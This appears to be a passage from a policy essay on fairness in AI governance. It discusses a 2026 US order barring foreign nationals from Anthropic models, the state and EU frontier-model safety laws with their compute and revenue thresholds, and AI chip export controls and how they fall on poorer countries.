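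The nationality rule would exclude about 96% of the world's population, but it is a crude way to exclude spies. An American criminal keeps access, and a foreign agent can borrow an American's account. The rule also adds less protection than it might seem to, because Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The people newly excluded were therefore mainly in allied countries or living in the United States. The best counterargument is that such blocks can fail. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* mentions reports that a Chinese group had gained access to the model. If that is right, there was a case for better checks on who was using it, though a spy who can get past a block on Chinese users may also get past a wider block on foreign nationals.

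Vetting is more precise, and its benefits can spread beyond the list. If a partner repairs a flaw in widely used software, the hospital in Berlin gets the repair too. Anthropic reports that the first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But the hospital's own programs stay unchecked, and Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need such tools. A list of about 100 names covers perhaps one in a thousand or fewer. It also favours large organisations that officials already know, and whoever keeps the list can use it to reward friends and punish critics.

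Keeping everyone out treats Americans and foreigners more evenly than the other two rules do, and it gives officials no chance to favour some customers over others. It can still be uneven between companies, since Anthropic lost its two newest products while its competitors went on selling theirs. It also takes the model from defenders as well as attackers. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. IAPP quotes their complaint that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

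Whether they were right depends on what attackers could do with other models. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that they could do everything in Amazon's report that had caused concern. If so, the shutdown denied attackers very little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, since the claim it was testing had led to the shutdown of its best products, but the government published no evidence to the contrary.

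### Does the nationality rule treat ways of life equally?

The nationality rule satisfies neutrality of treatment, which is about how rules accommodate rival conceptions of the good. Nationality isn't such a conception, and American Catholics, American atheists and Americans who live for science could all have used Fable 5 under the rule.

The order would pass a test of neutral reasons even though its effects are uneven. Some ways of life have millions of American followers, while others have almost none, so a ban on foreign nationals excludes nearly everyone who follows the less American ones. But a religion can't complain of unequal treatment merely because it has few American members, just as Patten's cricketers can't merely because there are few of them.

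Passing the neutrality test does little to defend the order. Suppose two researchers at Anthropic, one from Ohio and one from Toronto, both think that making AI safe is the most worthwhile thing they could do with their lives. Lutnick's first letter let the Ohioan keep working with Mythos 5 but barred the Canadian from it. They hold the same conception of the good, so the state has not favoured one conception over another. Yet the Canadian has lost what Patten wants neutrality to protect, a fair chance to live by her conception of the good, and she can't quickly become an American to get it back. Her complaint is that the state singled out foreign nationals.

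States often single out foreigners, for instance when they decide who may vote or settle. The question is whether nationality was relevant to the danger, and the details of the order suggest that it was at best a rough guide. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the legal definition of a foreign person excludes lawful permanent residents of the United States. A Chinese citizen with permanent residence would therefore have kept access, while a British engineer on a temporary visa would have lost it. On 26 June, the government gave access to the foreign employees of approved organisations, so it evidently thought that an employer's checks could deal with any risk they posed. A rule that gave access to anyone who passed such checks would have met the same concern without treating citizenship as a sign of danger.

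The order may never have been aimed at foreigners. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports a US official's account that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick after reading the letter and realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. On this account, the government wanted a recall and used a rule about foreigners to get one. That weakens the complaint that the order singled out foreigners for the two weeks when nobody had access. The complaint regains its force from 26 June, when approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back and Anthropic's foreign partners had to wait.

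### The case for acting quickly

The government argued that it had warned Anthropic and could not wait. Sacks said that officials had learned of the problem from a partner both sides trusted, and had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, so the government reluctantly acted. One official told Axios that models as capable as Mythos needed to go through the administration so that it could first strengthen the government's own defences. A letter takes effect at once, but a new regulation normally requires public notice and a comment period, during which attackers could do a lot of damage.

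Anthropic disputed most of this. A source at the company told Axios that the government gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, without giving any details of the threat. Anthropic argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, and that nobody could release a new model if every narrow gap led to a recall. The official who spoke to Axios said that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency found Anthropic's first repairs inadequate. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards can still fall short of what a government wants from a model of this kind.

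Uncertainty of this sort is a fair argument for a brief emergency order, because an official who hears on a Thursday night that a dangerous tool may be loose can't be expected to finish an inquiry by Friday. But the argument weakens as the days pass. The government took two weeks to make its first exception, and it never published the standard that Anthropic had to meet.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that the June order had more to do with this political dispute than with security. Sacks denied it. Outsiders can't settle the question without seeing the evidence. This is one reason to publish the criteria for such orders, so that people can check whether officials treated a company they disliked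 in the same way as the others.

### Was the order lawful?

Lutnick relied on export control law, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 statute that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries will benefit.

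Both grounds are open to challenge. The regulation concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the order covered foreigners from every country. It is also unclear whether anyone exported anything. Under the deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a user of Fable 5 only sends questions and gets answers, and never sees the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. For years the department had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

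The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review considers this reply weak, because the rules do not treat ordinary software as an export just because someone might, with enough effort, work out its source code. By contrast, Rozenshtein (2026), writing in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* before the letter became public, thought the government plausibly had the authority it claimed. He suggested that a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they helped someone carry out cyberattacks. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and the government lifted it a week later.

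Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick what evidence the department had, whether it had judged all models by the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

### A statute, or a quiet word

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its interest in procedure predated the order. Hendrix (2026) notes in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* that two days earlier Amodei had called for mandatory testing of advanced models by qualified third parties.

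A statute would improve on the letter for everyone, because companies would know the standard in advance and a court could check whether officials had applied it. The people whom the June order excluded would benefit less. American legislators answer to American voters, so a statute could bar foreigners just as firmly as the letter did, and it would be harder to reverse. Foreign governments and customers could better predict the rules but would have no say in them.

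The GPT-5.6 request was even less like a statute than the order was. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's chief executive told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer. When the limit ended, a White House official told Axios that no permission was "required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that ruled out mandatory licensing. Formally, OpenAI had only agreed to a request, but it did so two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's best models off the market, so refusing would have looked risky. A customer whom officials kept off OpenAI's list had no formal government decision to challenge in court.

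### How other countries and users responded

*America's Anthropic blackout won't make the world safer* (The Spectator Australia, 2026) criticised the order for treating a researcher in London, a developer in Tokyo and a company in Berlin as equally dangerous. Businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers usually had no remedy under their contracts, because the provider had not failed and was obeying the law.

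Leaders of allied countries mostly talked about dependence. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder. *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) quotes him as saying that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be wrong not to learn from the episode and diversify. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met that week, and one policy researcher told Fortune (2026) that the six besides the United States were annoyed at the "differential treatment".

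In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis (2026) warns against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, given what Lutnick reportedly told Amodei. But a country that depends on a foreign model has to worry about losing it whatever the motive. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal in a crisis, and that possibility was enough to make friendly European countries pay for their own system.

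A government that restricts access could offset some of the harm abroad by negotiating guarantees of access for allied hospitals and power companies, giving notice before a withdrawal, or requiring approved partners to share their repairs quickly with everyone who uses the same software. Sharing repairs is the easiest of these to defend, because it protects people abroad without giving them access to the model. Guarantees are harder to make credible, because the government that gives them can withdraw them. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise smaller countries to combine guarantees with open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can run without the developer's permission. Attackers can run those models too, so if more countries rely on them, an American order will do less to keep dangerous capabilities from attackers.

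Vetting has continued since the government lifted its order. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model that the company released in November 2026 only to organisations that pass its own verification programmes. If Patten is right that the duty of neutrality does not bind private parties as it binds governments, Anthropic can choose among applicants more freely than the Commerce Department, but an organisation it turns away is just as poorly defended as one that Lutnick left off his list.

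## Safety laws that apply only to the largest developers

Lutnick's letter named one company and two of its models. Legislatures usually describe a kind of developer instead, and leave each firm to check whether it fits the description. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's AI Act all place their heaviest duties on developers that used more than a set amount of compute to train a model. The three state laws impose those duties only if the developer also earns more than a set amount of money.

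### What the four laws require

The state laws define catastrophic risk the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

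Like the June order, these laws put survival first only in a loose sense, but their purpose is easy to agree with. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that SB 315 passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5.

In the findings that open California's statute (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the legislature says it wanted to warn the public about serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". New York's findings, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeat much of California's wording but omit that line. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has no findings, but JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) quotes Governor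 JB Pritzker's aim of "responsible innovation and growth".

The EU's reason is broader because its definition of systemic risk, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. People disagree more about what harms society than about whether a nerve-gas attack is harmful, so this reason is harder for everyone to accept.

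The table counts compute in operations, the individual calculations that a computer performs during training.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the heaviest duties | Over $10^{26}$ operations, and over $500 million in revenue the year before | Same as California | Same as California | Over $10^{25}$ operations, or designation by the European Commission |
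| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Framework and model reports as in California; report incidents within 72 hours; register; share the regulator's costs | New York's duties, plus whistleblower protection and a yearly independent audit | Evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; notify the Commission |
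| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; first audits in 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

A safety framework is a document in which a company explains how it decides whether a model could be dangerous and what it will do if so. The company chooses the tests and safeguards, and the state can fine it for breaking its own rules. A company with a lax framework can therefore comply with the law by following that framework.

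A developer that passes the compute threshold but earns less than $500 million has lighter duties, which include publishing basic facts about each new model and reporting serious incidents. But the fines for failing to do so in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* apply only to large developers, so these duties are close to voluntary for a smaller firm.

### How a threshold picks out a few firms

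These laws don't name any companies, but people in the industry know which ones they cover. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also incorrectly claims that no model had reached $10^{26}$ operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates that two public models had passed that threshold by April 2025, and about 30 had passed the EU's lower threshold.

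A fixed compute threshold covers more firms over time. The compute used for leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year, which is about tenfold every year and a half. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 81 models above $10^{26}$ operations by the end of 2028, and 165 above $10^{25}$. The revenue test in the state laws will still exempt small firms from the heaviest duties, but the EU has no such test. According to interface, a European think tank, the drafters of the EU's code of practice expected its safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 providers at a time.

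Regulating only developers above a compute threshold is fair if more compute makes a model more dangerous, just as it is fair to have safety rules only for lorries because a lorry does more damage than a bicycle. But compute measures the resources used to train a model, and only roughly indicates what the model can do. California's legislature found that models from smaller companies may also pose catastrophic risks in future, and that it might then need another law.

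The revenue test is harder to defend on grounds of risk. Suppose two firms train equally capable models, and one earns $600 million a year and the other $400 million. The danger is the same, but only the firm with the higher revenue must publish a framework. It is fair to consider revenue as a sign that a firm can afford to comply, but revenue has nothing to do with how dangerous the firm's model is. It is also an imperfect guide to wealth, since a start-up with billions from investors but few customers would be exempt.

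Objections to either test are mostly about uneven burden rather than neutrality.

### Do the laws burden the leaders or protect them?

Some critics think the laws load leading firms with paperwork and slow down useful work. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had a related objection to the first version of the RAISE Act, which she said would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

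The evidence on compliance costs is poor. For AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, a researcher at the free-market think tank asked several chatbots to read the RAISE Act, apparently the version before it was amended, and estimate how many hours compliance would take. Their estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours. Even at $200 an hour, the higher figure is $562,000, or about 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest firm that the heavier duties cover. That leaves out Illinois's audits and both states' fees, and AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* calls estimates of compliance costs "notoriously unreliable". Still, the true cost would have to be many times higher to slow a large developer's research.

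The state laws let a developer release a model without prior approval and publish its report the same day. The EU could slow a company down more. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists the power to restrict a model's availability or order its recall. Under the limits in the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company with $50 billion in turnover could also be fined $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

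Other critics argue that safety laws entrench the leading firms, which can bear fixed costs more easily than their challengers. If compliance costs $5 million whatever a firm's size, it takes 1% of revenue at a firm that earns $500 million and 0.01% at one that earns $50 billion. New York and Illinois may add to this effect by charging large developers for the cost of regulation in "pro rata" shares, without specifying what the shares are proportional to. If six firms split a $12 million bill equally, each pays $2 million, which is a much heavier burden for the smallest firm.

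The revenue test protects most newcomers. A start-up with $100 million in sales spends almost nothing on compliance, while its established competitors bear the full cost. A challenger that has just passed $500 million in revenue has the strongest complaint, because it takes on every duty at once while its rivals are still many times its size.

Audits could make this worse. An auditor in Illinois must have experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. There may not be many such auditors. An earlier draft of SB 53 delayed audits until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Illinois will start in 2028. If auditors are scarce, their prices will rise, and the smallest firms on the list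 will have the most trouble affording them.

Influence over the regulator is harder to measure. The Commission's AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers of the most advanced models since August 2025, and calls these dialogues its first tool of choice. A regulator has to talk to the firms it regulates, but if it talks mainly to the leading ones, it can easily come to see their way of working as good practice. The state laws carry a similar risk, because developers must explain how their frameworks incorporate the industry's agreed best practices, and the leading companies had frameworks before any law required them.

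### Who wanted what

The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). The bill replaced SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety had helped draft and Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed. SB 1047 would have required safety testing and made companies legally liable for harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch".

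Negotiators also scaled back New York's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final deal dropped audits and whistleblower protections and lowered the fines. Advocates of stricter rules evidently didn't get all they wanted in either state.

France and Germany pushed for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (Reuters, 2025) lists the French developer Mistral, alongside Google and OpenAI, among the companies whose models the rules cover. The Commission can raise the threshold by itself, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, although tens more models were about to pass the threshold, according to *AI model providers'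 outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

This history gives little support to the idea that leading firms designed the laws to keep competitors out, but it doesn't disprove that idea, because groups that didn't sponsor a bill may still have influenced it. Records of companies' meetings with legislators, and of the amendments they asked for, would be better evidence.

It is also early to judge the effects on the market. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws don't apply until January. DLA Piper (2026) wrote in July that the impact of Illinois's audits "remains to be seen", including whether published audit reports would affect firms that build products on the audited models. A proper test would compare investment, new entrants and takeovers among firms just above and just below the $500 million threshold. With only five to eight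 firms covered, a real effect would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in a fast-moving industry.

### Developers who let anyone download their models

The state laws count releasing an open-weight model as deploying it, so an open developer has the same duties as a company that keeps its model on its own servers and sells access.

The duties are harder to fulfil for developers who release their models' weights. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, block a customer or take the model offline. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this and may learn about an attack from news reports. A recall order from the Commission wouldn't remove the copies on other people's computers.

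These laws can also assign responsibility in odd ways. Suppose a stranger downloads a model and removes its safeguards with a little extra training. The stranger probably isn't a "frontier developer", because the state definitions cover only people who themselves used enough compute to pass the threshold. But the company that published the model may still have to report what the stranger's version does.

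The state laws allow for some of this. In California, the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. The developer's duty to describe how it secures model weights covers only unreleased weights, so publishing weights isn't a breach. An open developer can also write a framework that relies on thorough testing before release rather than on monitoring afterwards. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo in which Hochul wrote that, when an outsider has modified a model, the developer may describe in its report the limits of what it knows. The 2026 bill amending the act doesn't include that assurance, though it lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

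Some developers favor openness because it wins customers, others because they are morally committed to it. In *Openness in AI development* (2026), written for the digital rights group Access Now, Giandana Gigena presents openness as a path to long-term independence and a way to give people more agency over AI. A researcher who has built her career on the belief that everyone should be able to study and change AI tools holds something close to a conception of the good. If she could obey a safety law only by keeping her model's weights private, the law would affect her much as a ban on candles affects a congregation that lights them when it prays.

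Her complaint is weaker than that of the Canadian engineer whom the June order shut out. Nationality was at best a rough guide to danger, whereas publishing weights bears directly on the risk because nobody can withdraw them. A law may therefore impose a stricter duty on her if a milder one wouldn't protect people as well. By this standard, the American laws seem to treat her fairly, because she can publish the model as long as she tests it and reports honestly. The EU's rules are more demanding. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, open models are exempt from some documentation duties, but they lose the exemption if they count as systemic risks, and their developers must then reduce risks from copies they don't control.

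The revenue test also distinguishes developers motivated by conviction from commercial ones surprisingly well. A non-profit collective that gives its models away will rarely earn $500 million, so it will usually avoid the heavy duties in the three states. But in the EU, it would have the same duties as Google if it trained a large enough model.

Hospitals and small countries that rely on open-weight models would also lose if these duties discouraged developers from publishing them.

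### Ways to make the burden more even

Exemptions are the simplest remedy, but they can be arbitrary. New York exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, but not the same work at an independent laboratory or a university in New Jersey. Exemptions also remove a law's protections along with its costs, which is a serious drawback if a small firm's model turns out to be dangerous.

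Duties that rise with risk avoid some of this. The EU has basic documentation duties for general-purpose models and heavier ones for those with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* and its annex, the Commission can also move a model into the heavier group because of its capabilities or number of users, even if it used less compute than the threshold. Bertuzzi reports that experts including Yoshua Bengio support letting firms rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold is dangerous. Judging each model by what it can do would be fairer than counting operations, but it would give officials more discretion and make it harder for firms to predict which rules they will face. California's Department of Technology must weigh the same considerations when it recommends changes to the state's definitions each year.

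Public help can lower costs without reducing protection. SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public computing service that would widen access for researchers, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The California Legislature described the cost of running it as unknown but potentially significant. CalCompute would help people build and study models more than it would help them comply with the law.

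A regulator could do more for the smallest covered firms by publishing model frameworks and paying part of their first audit. New York and Illinois could also set their fees in proportion to revenue. If the six firms in the earlier example earned $150 billion in total and one of them earned $600 million, that firm's share of the $12 million bill would fall from $2 million to $48,000.

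## Limits on AI chips by country, and the nuclear treaty as a precedent

The size thresholds in the state and EU laws count compute after a developer has used it. The United States also controls who can buy compute by requiring exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to certain countries. These limits can determine whether any company or university in a country is able to train a large model.

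### Why governments control chips

Training a model takes data, algorithms and chips. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but a chip can only be in one place, and a data centre with tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. Few companies can make the best chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The United States also claims legal authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a licensing office in Washington can regulate most of the world's supply.

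*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces the policy partly to Ben Buchanan, who argued that compute gave the United States a more durable advantage than data because officials can inspect and license chips. Since October 2022, the United States has used that advantage to slow China's military modernisation.

### The Diffusion Framework of January 2025

A week before it left office, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world through the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the framework. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) describe its three groups of countries.

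| Group | Members | Supply of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18, including Australia, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom | No limit |
| Middle tier | About 120 countries | 50,000 per country, or 100,000 if the government signed an agreement with the United States |
| Adversaries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | None |

The middle tier's cap had exceptions. An order of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and didn't count towards the cap. A company that met American security standards could apply for its own allowance of up to 320,000 chips over two years. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), companies from almost anywhere outside the adversary group could apply. Companies from the United States and its closest allies could seek a wider status, which let them place up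 to 7% of their worldwide capacity in a middle-tier country.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warns that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. The White House gave similar reasons and did not mention extinction, so this policy too put survival first only in the loose sense. The White House also wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", and BIS cited a 2018 statute under which national security requires American leadership in technology. People abroad could share the fear of attacks but had little reason to share the aim of American leadership. The same was true of the June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two models. Harithas (2025) describes the Framework as trying to balance several competing aims in one formula.

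### What a middle-tier country would have lost

Every middle-tier country had the same basic cap, whatever its population. The cap allowed one chip for every 27 people in Estonia and one for every 29,000 in India. Within the European Union, Germany and France were in the top tier and could buy without limit, while Estonia, Poland and Portugal were in the middle tier.

If 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips ran at 40% of their top speed for a hundred days, they would perform about $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ operations, enough to pass the threshold in California's law. But the cap of 50,000 chips covered a whole country for three years, and the American developer xAI had already put twice as many chips in a single data centre in Memphis in 2024.

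Middle-tier countries would have lost control of AI more than access to it. An American company with the wider status could have built a huge data centre in Malaysia without using any of the country's allowance, and Malaysians could have rented time on it. A Malaysian company would have needed the US government's approval to build one as large. Malaysian customers would have had AI services either way, but those using the American data centre would have depended on a company that must obey an American order to cut off their service. The June order showed that such a cutoff could happen.

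The cap would hardly have mattered at first in the poorest countries, because 50,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each would cost $1.5 billion, excluding buildings and power. It would have most constrained countries with the money and ambition to build on a large scale, such as India, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

### Withdrawal, and the rules in late 2026

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the Framework, two days before exporters had to start complying. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) criticizes the Framework for burdening American companies and harming relations with dozens of countries it had downgraded to "second-tier status". So the American government itself took up the complaint about unequal treatment, though mainly as a diplomatic problem. The announcement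 also promised to maintain American dominance in AI.

In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. One of the conditions in the Federal Register (2026) capped shipments to China and Macau at half the number of the same product sold for use in the United States. Gupta and Reddie think officials relaxed the rule because they had never defined the harm they wanted to prevent, so no evidence about that harm could stop them. Selling the chip to the main rival for a share of the proceeds makes it harder to tell a friendly country that safety requires a limit on its supply, although the government could reply that the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip.

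A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed most of the Framework, including the caps that BIS had never enforced (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It also closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent in Malaysia the chips they couldn't import. Since 2009, BIS had not treated renting out computing power as an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get around the limits on shipments.

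Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with an American headquarters or parent.

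Two identical data centres in Johor, Malaysia, could therefore be treated differently, with only the Malaysian-owned one needing a licence for its chips. Ownership has some bearing on the risk of smuggling, because American officials can more easily investigate and punish a company with a parent in the United States. But it is a rough guide, as nationality was in June, and a careful Malaysian company has the same complaint as the Canadian engineer who could not use Mythos 5.

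Malaysia has a lot to lose. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit (S$38.9 billion). A property consultant told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not pulled out. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project, speaking anonymously within days of the rule, guessed that up to half the future capacity that operators had signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen".

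The worry about smuggling has some basis. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China, and on 24 November the United States put it and six related companies on a trade blacklist. Malaysia's trade ministry had operators told not to serve them. *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the trade minister had already urged data centres to comply with the new rule. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore was discussing the details with American officials. The rule already applies and Malaysia has no vote on it, though anyone may send BIS comments until 19 January 2027.

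### Critics from the global South

Gupta and Reddie argue that controls based on compute can look neutral while sorting countries by wealth and alliances. They write that for poorer countries the controls amount to "enforced technological underdevelopment", because local innovators have to rent software and infrastructure from rich countries. The controls also do not address dangers those countries already face, such as imported surveillance tools, automated policing and biometric systems that wrongly exclude people.

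Two examples support the claim about overlooked dangers fairly well, since a limit on large clusters would stop neither. Ukraine's army uses small models on computers about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200, and a dataset of Chinese origin was designed to train a model that picks out radar and missile parts on American and allied warships. The evidence for enforced underdevelopment is weaker, since Gupta and Reddie rely on earlier scholarship and offer no measurements from poorer countries. Many of those countries would have run out of money for chips long before they reached the Framework's cap. The paper is also about weapons, so it does not settle whether a very large model might escape its developer's control, a risk for which the amount of compute probably matters more.

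*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reviewed African countries' national AI strategies and the African Union's continental one. Only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability, and no African country had an AI safety institute. The paper also describes harms from much simpler systems. For example, Uganda's police said facial recognition had helped them catch more than 836 suspects, but activists fear the government will use it against its opponents.

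For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued by ten African governments and the African Union between 2023 and 2026. They also read the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union, and graded each document by hand for its tone, its emphasis on development and its attention to risk. All thirteen national strategies strongly emphasised development, and six contained little about safety. The risks they discussed were mostly immediate, such as disinformation and privacy breaches. The method captures how governments present AI in public, which may differ from what officials do.

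Iluobe and Selvan cite an estimate that Africa produces less than 0.5% of the world's machine-learning and large language models, although about 18% of the world's people live there. They also report that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

Iluobe and Selvan want African governments to take long-term dangers more seriously, and Segun and colleagues propose an African safety institute. Both object that other countries are writing the rules without African governments, but neither asks rich countries to stop worrying about catastrophe. Still, a minister whose country lacks reliable electricity can fully accept survival as a reason and put growth first.

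Burdening some countries more than others can also lead to unequal treatment of ways of life. If developers elsewhere build and test models for a few large languages, a community that teaches, prays and trades in a small one may find AI much less useful. Adapting an existing model to a new language takes far fewer than 1,700 chips, so the Framework's exemption for small orders would have protected most attempts to fix this, though a stricter cap might prevent them.

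### The case for limiting supply

A defender of limits can argue that poorer countries benefit from them too. If $n$ developers can each build a dangerous model, and each has an independent chance $\varepsilon$ of causing a global catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1%, five developers create a risk of 0.5% a year and fifty create a risk of 4.9%. A farmer in Kenya bears as much of that risk as an engineer in California, and may bear more if the catastrophe is an engineered pandemic and the nearest hospital is far away. More competitors also put more pressure on each to skip safety tests, and inspectors would find it harder to watch fifty large clusters than five.

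This is a strong argument for having few developers, but a weak one for restricting only the countries that are behind. Suppose the five leaders have more capable models and so carry a risk of 1% a year each, while 45 followers would carry 0.1% each. Stopping all the followers would cut the total risk from 9.1% a year to 4.9%, and stopping the five leaders would cut it to 4.4%. These figures are invented, but anyone who thinks more capable models are more dangerous has to take the leaders' share of the risk seriously.

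### What the nuclear treaty promised

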